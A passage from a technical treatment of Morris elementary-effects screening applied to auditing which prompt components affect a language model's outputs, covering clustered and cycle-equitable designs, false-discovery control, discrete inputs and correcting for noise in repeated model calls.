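The drawback of clustering is clearest for inputs with curved effects. Each input takes only two values within a cluster, so an input with a curved effect and no interactions produces the same elementary effect m times. Input 7 of the test function nearly fits this description, and it looks linear if every cluster uses the same pair of levels. The table shows four ways to get twelve effects for each of twenty inputs.

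| Clusters | Effects per input in each | Runs | Chance that all clusters use the same pair of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (trajectories) | 1 | 252 | 1 in 2,048 |
| 6 | 2 | 186 | 1 in 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 147 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 109 | certain |

Clustering compares less favorably with trajectories at an equal number of runs than at an equal number of effects. The 147 runs are exactly enough for seven trajectories, and the chance that all seven use the same pair of levels is only 1 in 64.

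When inputs interact, the 49-run design can also estimate μ less precisely than trajectories that use the same number of queries. Fifteen of its inputs sit in blocks of three. Each of these has four effects in a cluster, one for each combination of the other two inputs in its block, while the remaining seventeen inputs keep the same settings. If inputs have two settings and the input's effect depends equally on each of the other nineteen, averaging the four effects cancels the influence of the two inputs in its block but not that of the other seventeen. The average therefore still has 17/19 of the variance of a single effect. Three clusters then estimate μ about as precisely as 3 × 19/17 = 3.4 trajectories would, but take as many queries as seven.

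The usual variance formula also underestimates the spread of clustered effects because it treats them as independent. For the twelve effects in this example, the estimated variance is about 23% too low on average. Fédou and Rendas corrected their variances for the clustering, but ordinary Morris software may not, so it's worth checking before using it on clustered runs.

Clusters can help distinguish curvature from interaction, although Morris's statistics don't use this advantage. A large σ from trajectories could reflect either. Within a cluster, every effect of an input uses the same two values of that input, so if the output is deterministic, any difference between those effects must come from the other inputs and proves an interaction. Effects that agree within each cluster but differ between clusters suggest curvature, though an interaction with an input outside the block would look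 the same. Fédou and Rendas propose tests along these lines, which would compare the distribution of effects in separate neighbourhoods instead of pooling all the effects into one standard deviation.

Shi and Chen (2021) are more optimistic about clustering in *Cluster sampling for Morris method made easy*. They treat it as two-level sampling, first of a cluster's location and then of the effects within it, and derive how best to divide a budget between the levels. In their numerical tests, their clustering algorithm and budget rules outperformed existing plans, both clustered and unclustered. The best division depends on how much of the variation lies within a cluster, which an auditor rarely knows beforehand. Without a pilot to estimate this, trajectories are the safer choice for the initial sorting.

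### Naming the interacting pairs

After the sorting, the auditor may know that seven inputs have variable effects without knowing which of them interact. An interaction makes the effects of at least two inputs vary, so if the output is deterministic and only one input has a large σ, that input probably has a curved effect. If two or more inputs have a large σ, the auditor needs mixed differences to find which ones interact.

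The 49-run design happens to contain squares for 19 of the 190 pairs, so three copies with the inputs in random order have only a 27% chance of covering any given pair.

Campolongo and Braddock proposed a systematic approach in 1999. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues give their second-order elementary effect of inputs i and j as

EE_ij = | SEE_ij − EE_i/Δ_j − EE_j/Δ_i |

where SEE_ij is the change in output when both inputs move, divided by Δ_iΔ_j. When all three terms start from the same run, this is the mixed difference divided by Δ_iΔ_j, without its sign. For the worked example and the instruction, with steps of 1, it is |2 − 12 − 10| = 20. An auditor should keep the sign as well, since it shows whether two components reinforce or undercut each other.

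To save runs, Campolongo and Braddock ordered the changes using the solution to an old puzzle about handcuffing prisoners in rows so that each pair is side by side only once. Cropp and Braddock developed the approach further in 2002 as the New Morris Method. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues estimated that it needs about d² runs per repetition for d inputs, so ten repetitions take about 1,440 runs for 12 inputs and 5,760 for 24. They therefore applied the method to only 12 of their 24 inputs.

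Fédou and Rendas's *cycle-equitable* designs, which they published in full in 2015, need fewer runs. Such a design has the same number of edges along every direction and exactly c squares for every pair of inputs, so it gives c mixed differences for each pair. Fédou, Menez and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting Morris method*, compare the number of runs per repetition with those of earlier plans:

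| Design | Squares per pair | Runs | 7 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate square for each pair | 1 | 2d(d − 1) | 84 | 760 |
| New Morris Method | 1 | d² − d + 2 | 44 | 382 |
| Cycle-equitable | 1 | (d² + d + 2)/2 | 29 | 211 |
| Cycle-equitable | 2 | d² − d + 2 | 44 | 382 |
| Cycle-equitable | 3 | (3d² − 7d + 10)/2 | 54 | 535 |

A clustered design can give the auditor two mixed differences per pair with the same number of queries that the New Morris Method needs for one. The design with one square per pair is also the smallest possible without further assumptions, because a model with a constant, 20 main effects and 190 pairwise interactions has 211 unknowns, and determining them takes at least 211 runs.

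The simplest design with one square per pair consists of every run with at most two inputs on. It measures every interaction with all other inputs off, so a single copy would miss an interaction between two inputs that appears only when a third is on, just as a single-baseline plan misses an effect that appears only when a second input is on. In another version, the square for inputs i and j, where i comes earlier in the order, has every input before i switched on. The remedy for both versions, as for ordinary elementary effects, is to repeat the design from random starting points with the inputs in random order.

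The auditor can then interpret the mean and spread of each pair's mixed differences much as Morris did those of single inputs. A mixed difference close to zero everywhere means the pair probably doesn't interact. A constant, nonzero mixed difference indicates an interaction that involves only these two inputs. If the mixed difference varies, either a third input is involved or the effects are curved. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues suggest measuring third-order effects only for the group with the highest spread, because the number of queries needed soon becomes prohibitive.

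The number of repetitions this takes is uncertain. *Convergence of sensitivity analysis methods for evaluating combined influences of model inputs* describes a lack of research on the question and reports that the median of the mixed effects competes well with the usual mean for reaching stable results.

Fédou and colleagues demonstrated both stages on the twenty-input function. They screened all twenty inputs with the 147-run design, then measured mixed differences only among the seven classed as nonlinear or interacting. The mixed differences showed that input 7 has a curved effect and no interactions with the other six, and that inputs 2 and 6 interact through a simple product. Both findings match how Morris built the function, apart from some small random terms.

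Screening inputs before looking for interacting pairs avoids most of the runs. Ten repetitions of the smallest cycle-equitable design take 2,110 runs for twenty inputs but 290 for seven. With the 147 screening runs, the two-stage total is 437. At 200 calls a run, that is 87,400 calls instead of 422,000. However, an input wrongly classed as negligible or additive never reaches the second stage, so its interactions stay hidden. Input 3, which came close to the negligible inputs in the earlier trial, belongs to eleven of the function's large interaction terms, counting only pairs and triples. Carrying a borderline input forward does less harm, since going from seven inputs to eight adds only eight runs per repetition.

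The result is an *interaction graph*, with a point for each input and a line between each interacting pair. If the graph splits into separate groups, the auditor can study each group on its own. Testing every combination within two groups of four on/off components takes 16 + 16 = 32 runs, compared with 256 for all eight components together. *Cycle Equitable Designs*, a page from I3S, the French laboratory where Fédou and Rendas worked, has Matlab code for generating the designs and computing the mixed effects.

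### Limiting false discoveries

For each input, an auditor must decide whether its average effect is large enough to matter and whether its effect varies. Twenty inputs therefore require forty decisions, and with that many, some inputs will cross a cut-off by chance.

Morris drew the lines μ = ±2σ/√r on the plot as a rough guide to the average effect, and treated inputs outside the wedge between them as important. In the three-input example from the previous section, x₃ has a μ of −6 and falls outside the wedge, whose edges for that input are at ±4.9. Input x₂ falls inside because its μ is zero, although its effects are as large as those of the others. Shi and Chen (2017), in *Controlled Morris Method*, call the wedge a commonsense rule without rigorous justification.

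*An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* (Shi, Chen and Shang, 2019) replaces such rules with formal tests. Its framework gathers elementary effects in clusters and screens every input for both a main effect and an interacting or nonlinear effect. It holds the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged effects, at a level the user chooses. If the framework flags fifteen of the forty possible effects at a rate of 10%, the auditor should expect one or two of them to be false alarms.

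Two of the same researchers had worked out a version without clusters three years earlier. Shi, Shang and Zhang (2016), in *Simulation Screening and False Discovery Rate Control for Both Main and Interaction*, proceed as follows:

1. The user sets one threshold for the mean effect and another for the standard deviation. The null hypotheses are that an input lies below each.
2. For each test, the procedure transforms the observed elementary effects so that their mean or variance sits exactly at the threshold.
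3. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the transformed effects. The p-value is the share of these samples with a test statistic more extreme than the one observed.
4. It pools the p-values for the means and the standard deviations of all inputs, and converts each into a q-value, roughly the lowest false discovery rate at which that effect would count as significant.

They tested this on the twenty-input function with thresholds between 5 and 20. Inputs 1 to 6 had a significant spread at every setting they report, and inputs 11 to 20 had neither a significant mean nor a significant spread. At the strictest settings, none of inputs 1 to 6 had a significant mean, so testing only means would have discarded all six. Input 7 never had a significant spread and was classed with the linear inputs, although its effect is curved. A formal test can't reveal curvature that the measured effects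 don't show, because resampling only rearranges those effects. For the same reason, an auditor with clustered runs should resample whole clusters, not single effects.

In a second experiment, with 100 inputs, the threshold on σ classed every input as interacting because many small interactions added up. The same could happen with prompts. If each of nineteen other components independently shifts an input's effect by one percentage point when present, and each is present half the time, σ is √19/2, or about 2.2 points. An auditor who sets the threshold at 2 points would class that input as interacting and then find no pair whose interaction is large enough to report.

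Limiting false discoveries also guards only against keeping a negligible input, which is less serious than missing an active one. The 2016 procedure does not directly control the chance of a miss, but the 2017 procedure does. It sets two thresholds for each quantity, a lower one for effects that don't matter and a higher one for effects that do. After each new elementary effect, it compares how probable the data are under the two hypotheses and stops when the data sufficiently favour one. It aims to limit both the chance of even one false alarm and the chance of even one miss across all the tests. To hold each chance at 5% for twenty inputs, each of the forty tests must limit each type of error to 0.05/40, or 0.125%. That is a demanding standard, and the number of runs is unknown in advance, which is awkward for an auditor with a fixed number of calls.

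All three procedures address deterministic simulations. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* also considers the implications for stochastic simulations, under assumptions common in experimental design, and relates Morris's method to sequential bifurcation, which tests inputs in groups. Shi and Chen (2018), in *Efficient budget allocation strategies for elementary effects method in stochastic simulation*, extend Morris's method directly to random outputs. They divide a fixed budget to limit both the error from sampling too few backgrounds and the error from the simulation's own randomness.

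## Does the three-way split survive when inputs are discrete?

Morris's method classifies prompt components less ambiguously than the numeric inputs he designed it for. A component that is either present or absent can't have a nonlinear effect of its own, so if identical queries always give identical outputs, a varying effect means that the component interacts with another input. Inputs with several unordered options, such as a choice among five role sentences, need a different analysis, and so do components that cannot appear together. An input's classification can also depend on which settings of the other inputs the auditor samples.

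### Two settings leave no room for curvature

A numeric input's effect can vary because of curvature or interaction. A present/absent input always moves between the same two settings, so its effect can depend only on the values of the other inputs.

Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues show this with a plot in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models* (2022). For each background, the auditor plots the output with and without the component and joins the two points with a line. If the component is additive, all the lines are parallel, so any difference in slope means there is an interaction. In the invented pass rates from the first section, the line for the worked example rises when the step-by-step instruction is absent and falls when it is present.

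Rutjens, Band and colleagues (2023) note in *Elementary effects for models with dimensional inputs of arbitrary type and range* that binary inputs require two levels and a step of 1. With only one pair of levels, there is no curvature for trajectories to miss. This also removes one drawback of clustered designs, but the effects in a cluster still come from similar settings of the other inputs.

An ordered input with three or more values can have a curved effect. If a prompt can contain zero to three worked examples, Morris's step is two examples, which compares 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. If it can contain one to three, there are only three levels, and Morris's step requires an even number. A step of one example then uses the middle value twice as often as the others, and a step of two never uses it. An auditor with few queries could test just the two extremes, which removes curvature from the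 results but gives no information about the values in between.

### The output as a sum of products

For present/absent inputs, a short calculation gives the exact meaning of μ and σ. Let z = 2x − 1, so that z is +1 when a component is present and −1 when it is absent. Any function of two such inputs has the form

f = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₁₂z₁z₂

With d inputs, there is one coefficient c_S for every set S of inputs, and each multiplies the product of the z's in that set:

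f = Σ_S c_S Π_{j∈S} z_j

Adding component i changes z_i from −1 to +1, a difference of 2. Terms without z_i cancel, which leaves

EE_i = 2 Σ_{S∋i} c_S Π_{j∈S, j≠i} z_j

Now suppose that the backgrounds are uniform, meaning that every combination of the other components is equally likely. Each z is then +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so every product of z's averages to zero. Only the term that contains z_i alone survives in the mean. In the mean of the squared effects, the cross-terms average to zero and each squared product equals 1. Therefore

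μ = 2c_i

σ² = 4 × (the sum of c_S² over all sets that contain i and at least one other input)

*Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) derives the same mean and mean square for the effects of present/absent inputs. For these inputs, the three classes have exact definitions. An input is negligible if every term that contains it has a zero coefficient, additive if the only one of those terms with a nonzero coefficient is the input's own, and interacting if a larger one has a nonzero coefficient.

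The calculation also connects Morris's statistics to Sobol' indices. The *unnormalised total Sobol' index* of an input, written V_i here, is the variance of the output when only that input varies, averaged over backgrounds. Dividing it by the output's total variance gives the total Sobol' index. If an output is equally likely to be a or b, its variance is (a − b)²/4, so V_i is a quarter of the mean squared effect:

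μ² + σ² = 4V_i

A function that equals 1 when both of two components are present, and 0 otherwise, provides a check. This is the logical AND, and its expansion is

f = ¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ + ¼z₁z₂

The effect of the first component is 0 without the second and 1 with it, so μ = ½, σ² = ¼ and μ² + σ² = ½. When only the first component varies, the output's variance is 0 without the second component and ¼ with it. The average of these two variances is V₁ = ⅛, so 4V₁ = μ² + σ², consistent with the identity.

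The invented pass rates have the expansion f = 66 + z₁ − 5z₁z₂, where z₁ is the worked example and z₂ is the instruction. The instruction has a μ of 0 because it has no term of its own, but the product term gives it a σ of 10. The product term also contributes 25 of the total variance of 1² + 5² = 26, or 96%.

### What an auditor can do with the identity

The auditor can estimate V_i directly by averaging the squared elementary effects and dividing by four. This doesn't require the coefficients, of which there are more than a million for twenty inputs, though some designs try to recover the few large ones. If a Morris trajectory starts at a uniformly random point, every later run is also uniformly random, so each elementary effect is measured with the other inputs at uniformly random settings.

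For present/absent inputs, the mean squared effect is a better guide to variance than μ*. Suppose one component always adds 1 point and another adds 16 points in one background out of sixteen. Both have a μ* of 1, but their mean squared effects are 1 and 16, so the second accounts for sixteen times as much variance.

Comparisons with numeric inputs need more care. Rutjens and colleagues show that an auditor must scale effects by each input's range to rank inputs correctly. Even then, equal values of μ* can represent different amounts of variance. A component that always adds 10 points when present contributes 10²/4 = 25 to the variance if it is present half the time. A numeric input with a linear effect of 10 points across its range contributes only 10²/12 ≈ 8.3 if its values are uniformly distributed, because many of those values lie near the middle of the range.

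The expansion provides two checks on the results. Every interaction term contains at least two inputs, so if all the inputs are present/absent, there cannot be just one interacting input. If a screen finds only one, the sample has missed at least one other. The auditor can also compare the sum of V_i over all inputs with the output's variance. They are equal for an additive function, and otherwise the sum is larger because it counts each interaction term once for every input in the term. For the invented pass rates, the sum is 26 + 25 = 51, almost twice the variance.

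Borgonovo and colleagues estimate the total index as half the variance of the effects. This works when each step goes between two independently drawn settings, so that it can go in either direction and leaves a present/absent input unchanged half the time. If an auditor applied the same rule to effects always measured from absent to present, every additive input would get an index of zero.

### Inputs with several unordered options

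Suppose a prompt contains one of three role sentences, A, B or C, with pass rates of 60%, 64% and 70% respectively, whatever the other inputs are. The role sentence is an additive input, but its Morris statistics depend on how the auditor orders the options, because elementary effects require a direction and these options have no natural order. The table pools the effects for all three pairs of options under two arbitrary orders.

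| Order of options | Pooled effects | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +4, +10, +6 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| A, C, B | +10, +4, −6 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

The values of σ come entirely from mixing different pairs of options. In both cases μ* is 6.7. With the second order, σ is almost as large, so the auditor would probably class the input as interacting.

Calculating μ and σ separately for each pair fixes this. In this example, σ is then 0 for all three pairs. Each pair of options gets its own class, rather than the whole input getting one, because switching from A to B might have a constant effect while switching from A to C interacts with other components.

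If each trajectory switches an input only once, between two randomly chosen options, each pair of options is soon left with few observed effects. Four options form six pairs, so ten trajectories give fewer than two effects per pair on average. It is more efficient to run every option of an input while holding the other inputs fixed, then move to the next input. An input with k options then needs k − 1 changes, and the outputs give the difference between any two options.

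In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) use a prompt of this kind to have two open-weight models complete "3+2=". One slot holds any of seven short texts, mostly instructions, or nothing, and ten worked examples are each present or absent. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. A trajectory that visited every option would take 1 + 7 + 10 = 18 runs, so ten trajectories would take 180. The slot's eight options form 28 pairs, but comparing each of the seven texts with the empty slot is enough to test for additivity, because if those seven differences are the same in every background, so are the other 21.

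Little has been published on elementary effects for discrete inputs. Rutjens and colleagues knew of no description of the method for inputs other than real numbers between 0 and 1. They extended it to integers and true/false inputs, and for categorical inputs they pointed to variance-based methods, which estimate Sobol' indices.

Variance-based methods adapt to discrete inputs more easily than Morris screening does, since variance does not depend on how the options are labelled. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) describes Wassily Hoeffding's expansion, which has one term for each set of inputs and needs neither an order nor a step size. The software library *GP+* (2023) calculates Sobol' indices for categorical inputs by drawing random numbers and assigning them to options. *Mixed-Variable Global Sensitivity Analysis For Knowledge Discovery And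 Efficient Combinatorial Materials Design* (2023) first fits a statistical model that places the options in a numeric space. *Distributional encoding for Gaussian process regression with qualitative inputs* (2025) uses first-order indices to find inputs with small main effects, then second-order indices to check whether those inputs interact.

Borgonovo and colleagues come closest to Morris because they compute differences between options at many settings of the other inputs. They tested a simulation of decision-making in organisations, with three inputs that could each be anarchic or hierarchical and seven numeric ones. They covered all 11,664 combinations, averaging 100 simulations for each, whereas ten ordinary Morris trajectories through ten inputs would use 110 combinations. The most important input was one of the three non-numeric ones, and they also found an interaction between a numeric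 and a non-numeric input.

### Combinations that cannot occur

An instruction to follow the format of the example above makes sense only if the prompt contains an example, so only three of the four combinations of these two components are usable. The auditor can measure the effect of adding the example without the instruction, and of adding the instruction when the example is present, but cannot calculate the mixed difference, which requires all four combinations. The two components may therefore look additive with respect to each other only because no run could have shown an interaction. The simplest solution is to merge them into one input with three options: neither, the example alone, or both.

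Contradictory instructions should be treated the same way. Lauziere and colleagues put "To do addition, add the two numbers" and "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" in the same slot, so no prompt contains both. Treating the seven texts as separate present/absent inputs would have produced 131,072 combinations, only one in sixteen of which would have used at most one text.

Excluding combinations also changes the averages. In Lauziere and colleagues' design, each text can appear with 1,024 combinations of examples, while each example can appear with 4,096 combinations of the other components. The usual formula for the Shapley value, a component's average contribution over combinations of the others, assumes that every combination is possible, so they had to change it. Borgonovo and colleagues note that total Sobol' indices become harder to interpret when inputs depend on one another.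 The identity μ² + σ² = 4V_i also relies on independent inputs. For numeric inputs, Mohebali has adapted Morris's method to cases where one input's range depends on the values of others.

Even when every combination of components makes sense, removing text also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after the gap. Suppose twenty components have the same length, and accuracy drops by 10 points whenever a prompt contains more than ten of them, regardless of their content. Adding a component changes accuracy only if exactly ten of the other nineteen are present, which happens in 17.6% of uniform backgrounds. Each component has a μ of −1.8 and a σ of 3.8, so all twenty look interacting although their content is irrelevant.

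Replacing the removed text with filler of equal length would keep length and position fixed. The elementary effect is then the difference between including the component and including the filler, which may have an effect of its own. Lauziere and colleagues included a single underscore among the seven texts they tested to measure how much a nearly meaningless token changes the result.

### The class depends on the backgrounds

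Consider a component that raises the pass rate by 4 points unless two other components are both present, in which case it lowers the pass rate by 4 points:

f = 60 + 4x₁ − 8x₁x₂x₃

An auditor who starts from the bare prompt and adds component 1 when at most one other component is present will measure an effect of +4 every time and classify component 1 as additive. If backgrounds are sampled uniformly, the effect is +4 in three quarters of cases and −4 in the rest, which shows that component 1 interacts. The table shows the results when components 2 and 3 are each present independently with probability q.

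| q | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | −2.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | −4.0 | 0 |

Component 1 is additive and helpful around the bare prompt, but additive and harmful around the full one. Auditors classify inputs by comparing σ with a threshold, so changing the probabilities of the two kinds of background can change how an interacting input is classified, even though its σ stays above zero whenever both kinds can occur. At q = 0.1, an auditor who ignores variation below one point would call this component additive.

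Uniform backgrounds simplify the mathematics but can match real prompts poorly. With twenty components, a random prompt contains ten on average, and only about one in 5,000 contains two or fewer. If the company's customers mostly send short prompts, the auditor learns little about those prompts from a uniform screen.

If each component i is present with probability q_i, independently of the others, the identity becomes V_i = q_i(1 − q_i)(μ² + σ²), with μ and σ calculated over backgrounds drawn with these probabilities. This follows from the variance of an output with two possible values. *A composition theorem for the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture* (2013) uses the same average variance to define an input's influence under unequal probabilities.

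Ordinary trajectories do not sample such backgrounds correctly because they switch every component once. A trajectory that starts with two components out of twenty ends with the other eighteen. Rutjens and colleagues describe a *radial* design, in which every change starts from the same baseline. This is the single-baseline plan repeated from several random baselines. Like a trajectory, it takes d + 1 runs per repetition, and if the auditor draws each baseline from the reference distribution, the backgrounds follow that distribution too.

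When the right distribution is unclear, the auditor can screen under several. *Incorporating deep uncertainty into the elementary effects method* (2016) does this by applying Morris's method to a model of Australian land use under different future scenarios. An auditor could similarly use one set of backgrounds for short prompts and another for long ones, and report both classifications.

### Effects that need several components at once

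Suppose adding a component raises the rate of harmful answers by 20 points, but only when four other components are all present. With uniform backgrounds, all four are present one time in sixteen. The chance that ten trajectories all miss that combination is (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%. If they do, all ten elementary effects are zero, and the auditor classifies the component as negligible.

The component is far from negligible by the usual measure. Its mean squared effect is 20²/16 = 25, the same as for a component that always adds 5 points. A single trajectory is enough to detect the constant effect, but the conditional one takes many more:

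| Other components required | Chance that 10 trajectories miss the effect | Trajectories needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 6% | 11 | 231 |
| 3 | 26% | 23 | 483 |
| 4 | 52% | 47 | 987 |
| 5 | 73% | 95 | 1,995 |

If the 20-point rise occurs only when all five components are present, each component has a 52% chance of looking negligible after ten trajectories, but the auditor is less likely to miss the whole combination. Each trajectory passes through six of the 32 settings of these components, so it includes the one with all five present with probability 6/32, and ten trajectories all miss it only 13% of the time. Often the auditor will find one or two of the five components and wrongly discard the rest.

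The auditor can still recover a discarded component by following up on any large, isolated effect. Starting from the background where the effect appeared, the auditor switches each of the other nineteen components in turn and measures the effect again. The effect disappears whenever the switched component is one of the four it requires, so the 38 runs identify all four.

Choosing the baselines differently can also make such effects easier to find. In a radial design, the auditor could draw a new probability between 0 and 1 for each baseline and include every component with that probability. Some baselines would then be nearly empty and others nearly full. On average, four given components are all present in one baseline out of five, so ten repetitions miss an effect that requires all four only 11% of the time. But if the effect requires two components to be present and two to be absent, the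 chance of missing it rises from 52% to 71%.

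## Does the split survive when the same query can give different answers?

Random answers break the rule that separates additive inputs from interacting ones. In a deterministic model, an additive input has a σ of exactly zero. A deployed language model may pass a test question on one call and fail it on the next, so the measured effects of every input vary, even those of inputs that do nothing. The three classes still exist, because each input still has an average effect in each background, but the auditor has to estimate how much of σ comes from the randomness and remove it.

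### How noise enters μ, μ* and σ

Let f(x) now stand for the average output over endless calls at setting x. A single call misses this average by a random error with variance s², and a run that averages n independent calls has an error variance of s²/n. The elementary effect of a present/absent input is the difference between two runs, so the two error variances add. Across trajectories, the expected value of the measured variance is

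σ²(measured) = σ² + 2s²/n

For a numeric input, the extra term is divided by Δ², which makes it 4.5s²/n for Morris's usual step of 2/3.

The errors average to zero, so μ stays unbiased. The mean absolute effect does not, because taking absolute values turns errors in both directions into positive numbers. If an input is inert and the errors are roughly normal, the expected value of μ* is

μ* = √(2/π) × √2 × s/√n = 2s/√(πn) ≈ 1.13 s/√n

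For a pass/fail output, s² = p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is largest at 50%, where s = 0.5. The table shows, in percentage points, what an auditor should expect from an inert component at that pass rate. The last column gives the standard error of one mixed difference, which combines four runs, so its noise variance is 4s²/n.

| Calls per run | σ | μ* | Standard error of a mixed difference |
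|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 31.6 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 14.1 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

In every row, the ratio σ/μ* is √(π/2), or about 1.25. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues classify any input with a ratio above 1 as strongly nonlinear or interacting, so an inert component would fall in that class however many calls the auditor made. Additive components are also hard to identify. One that always adds 10 points would need about 5,000 calls per run before its measured σ fell to a tenth of its effect.

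Some ways of saving runs also stop working. The sequential version of Morris's method stops testing an input once its σ passes a threshold, and with ten calls per run nearly every input would soon pass a threshold of 10 points. Formal tests, including Shi and Chen's 2017 procedure and those that control the false discovery rate, don't help either, because the measured effects of an inert input do vary.

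Interactions take more calls to measure than elementary effects. At a 50% pass rate, measuring an elementary effect with a standard error of 5 points takes 200 calls in each of two runs, or 400 in total. A mixed difference needs 400 calls in each of four runs, or 1,600. If the interaction is half as large as the elementary effect, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 6,400 calls, sixteen times as many as the elementary effect needs. At ten calls per run, the mixed difference of −20 points between the worked example and the step-by-step instruction would be indistinguishable from noise.

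The extra term is the same in trajectories and clustered designs, because two effects of one input never share a run. Effects of different inputs do share runs, so their errors are correlated. If the shared baseline of a radial design scores 10 points too low by chance, every component missing from it looks 10 points more helpful, and every component already in it looks 10 points less helpful. For a fixed number of calls, the noise variance of each effect is lowest when the baseline gets √d times as many calls as each other run. With twenty inputs, that variance is about 29% lower than with an equal split.

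### How much do answers vary?

The size of s depends heavily on what the auditor measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts, including a plain request, a creative persona and a version with spelling errors, and sent each prompt to each model 100 times at the provider's default settings. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas. They then divided the variance of each output by source:

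| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt together | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated calls | 10.6% | 33.7% |

An auditor usually studies one model, so the first row doesn't apply. Differences between repeated calls then account for 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas. To reduce the noise variance to a tenth of the variance due to prompts, the auditor would need three calls per prompt for originality and 23 for the number of ideas. These figures are averages over 12 models and one creative task, and the last row includes anything else that changed between calls, such as server load. Haase and colleagues warn that many published differences between prompts may be noise because the researchers took only one answer per prompt.

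*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes a test on questions with a correct answer. Three models answered 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats, for 72,000 calls. Differences between questions in the same subject area accounted for 43.4% of the variance, and differences between repeated calls for 19.8%. Wording accounted for 0.5% on its own and another 7.6% because its effect varied from question to question. A language model wrote the wordings as paraphrases, so larger changes to the prompt would probably account for more.

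Grading can add its own noise. Messing also had three models repeatedly judge the political leaning of fixed responses, so any variation between repeats came from the grading. Repeated calls caused 9.1% of the variance when the judges rated one response on a five-point scale, and 31.4% when they chose between two responses. An auditor who uses a model as the grader has to include this noise in s² by generating and grading a new answer on each repeat.

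Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose its most probable next word, but in practice this removes only part of the randomness. Haase and colleagues attribute the rest to parallel computation on graphics processors and to how servers batch requests. Messing cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that such differences can shift results by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. His own percentages pool temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, so they don't show how much noise is left at zero.

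Such shifts may also affect many calls at once. If all the calls in a run share an error with variance t², the run's error variance is t² + s²/n, which more calls can't bring below t². To prevent this, the auditor can send the calls of all runs in random order, so that a change on the server affects every run about equally.

### Taking the noise out of σ

The direct remedy is to estimate the noise from replicates and subtract it. The auditor estimates the error variance of each run, adds the variances of the two runs in each elementary effect, averages these sums over the trajectories, and subtracts the result from the measured σ². If each of a run's n calls uses a different, randomly chosen question, the estimated error variance is p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the run's observed pass rate. Each run needs its own estimate because pass/fail noise depends on the pass rate. The variance between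 calls, s², is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate but 0.09 at 90%. The regression models that Woods and Lewis review for screening assume the same error variance for every run.

Subtraction removes the bias but leaves the uncertainty. With ten trajectories, the corrected σ² of an inert input comes out negative more than half the time. The auditor can report a negative value as zero, but should keep the sign when averaging several such values. To hold the chance of a false alarm at 5% for each input, the auditor should call an input interacting only if the measured variance is at least 1.88 times the noise variance. An input then has an even chance of detection only if its true σ is about as large as the noise, which is 22 points at ten calls per run. With fifty trajectories, a σ of about 60% of the noise is enough. (These figures assume that the effects are normally distributed and the noise variance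 is known.)

Another approach avoids estimating the noise variance. The auditor splits the calls of each run into two independent batches, A and B, and calculates every elementary effect twice. The errors in the two batches are unrelated, so the effects vary together only as far as the true effect changes between backgrounds. Their covariance is therefore an unbiased estimate of σ²:

σ²(corrected) = [1/(r − 1)] Σ (EE_A − μ_A)(EE_B − μ_B)

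Here are invented effects, in percentage points, for an additive input and an interacting one:

| Input | Batch | Trajectory 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A | 14 | −2 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Additive | B | 9 | 8 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interacting | A | 15 | −13 | 16 | −10 | 2 |
| Interacting | B | 6 | −4 | 9 | −3 | 2 |

If the auditor averages the batches and ignores the noise, the additive input has a σ of 4.3, which is 87% of its mean effect, so it looks far from additive. Its covariance is −2, which shows no sign of an interaction. The interacting input has an uncorrected σ of 11.0 and a covariance of 100, so its corrected σ is 10.

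The covariance works for any kind of output and allows the noise to differ from run to run, but it is less precise. For an inert input, its standard error is about 41% larger than when subtracting a well-estimated noise variance, so it needs about twice as many trajectories to match that precision. The batches must also be independent. If the auditor sends both within the same minute, a temporary shift on the server may affect both and be mistaken for an interaction.

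The two batches can correct other statistics too. In the previous section, the mean squared effect of a present/absent input with uniform backgrounds equalled 4V_i, where V_i is the unnormalised total Sobol' index. Noise adds s²/2n to each estimate of V_i, or 10s²/n over twenty inputs, but it adds only s²/n to the output variance. A purely additive function would therefore appear to have many interactions. Replacing each squared effect with the product EE_A × EE_B removes this bias.

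No equally simple correction exists for μ*. The auditor can multiply each batch-B effect by the sign of the matching batch-A effect, then average the results. For an inert input, the expected value of this average is zero. The average understates μ* when effects are small compared with the noise, because the batch-A effects then often have the wrong sign.

### Using the same questions in every run

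A run's score depends partly on which questions it contains. If every run uses the same questions, the hard ones lower all the scores together, and their effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

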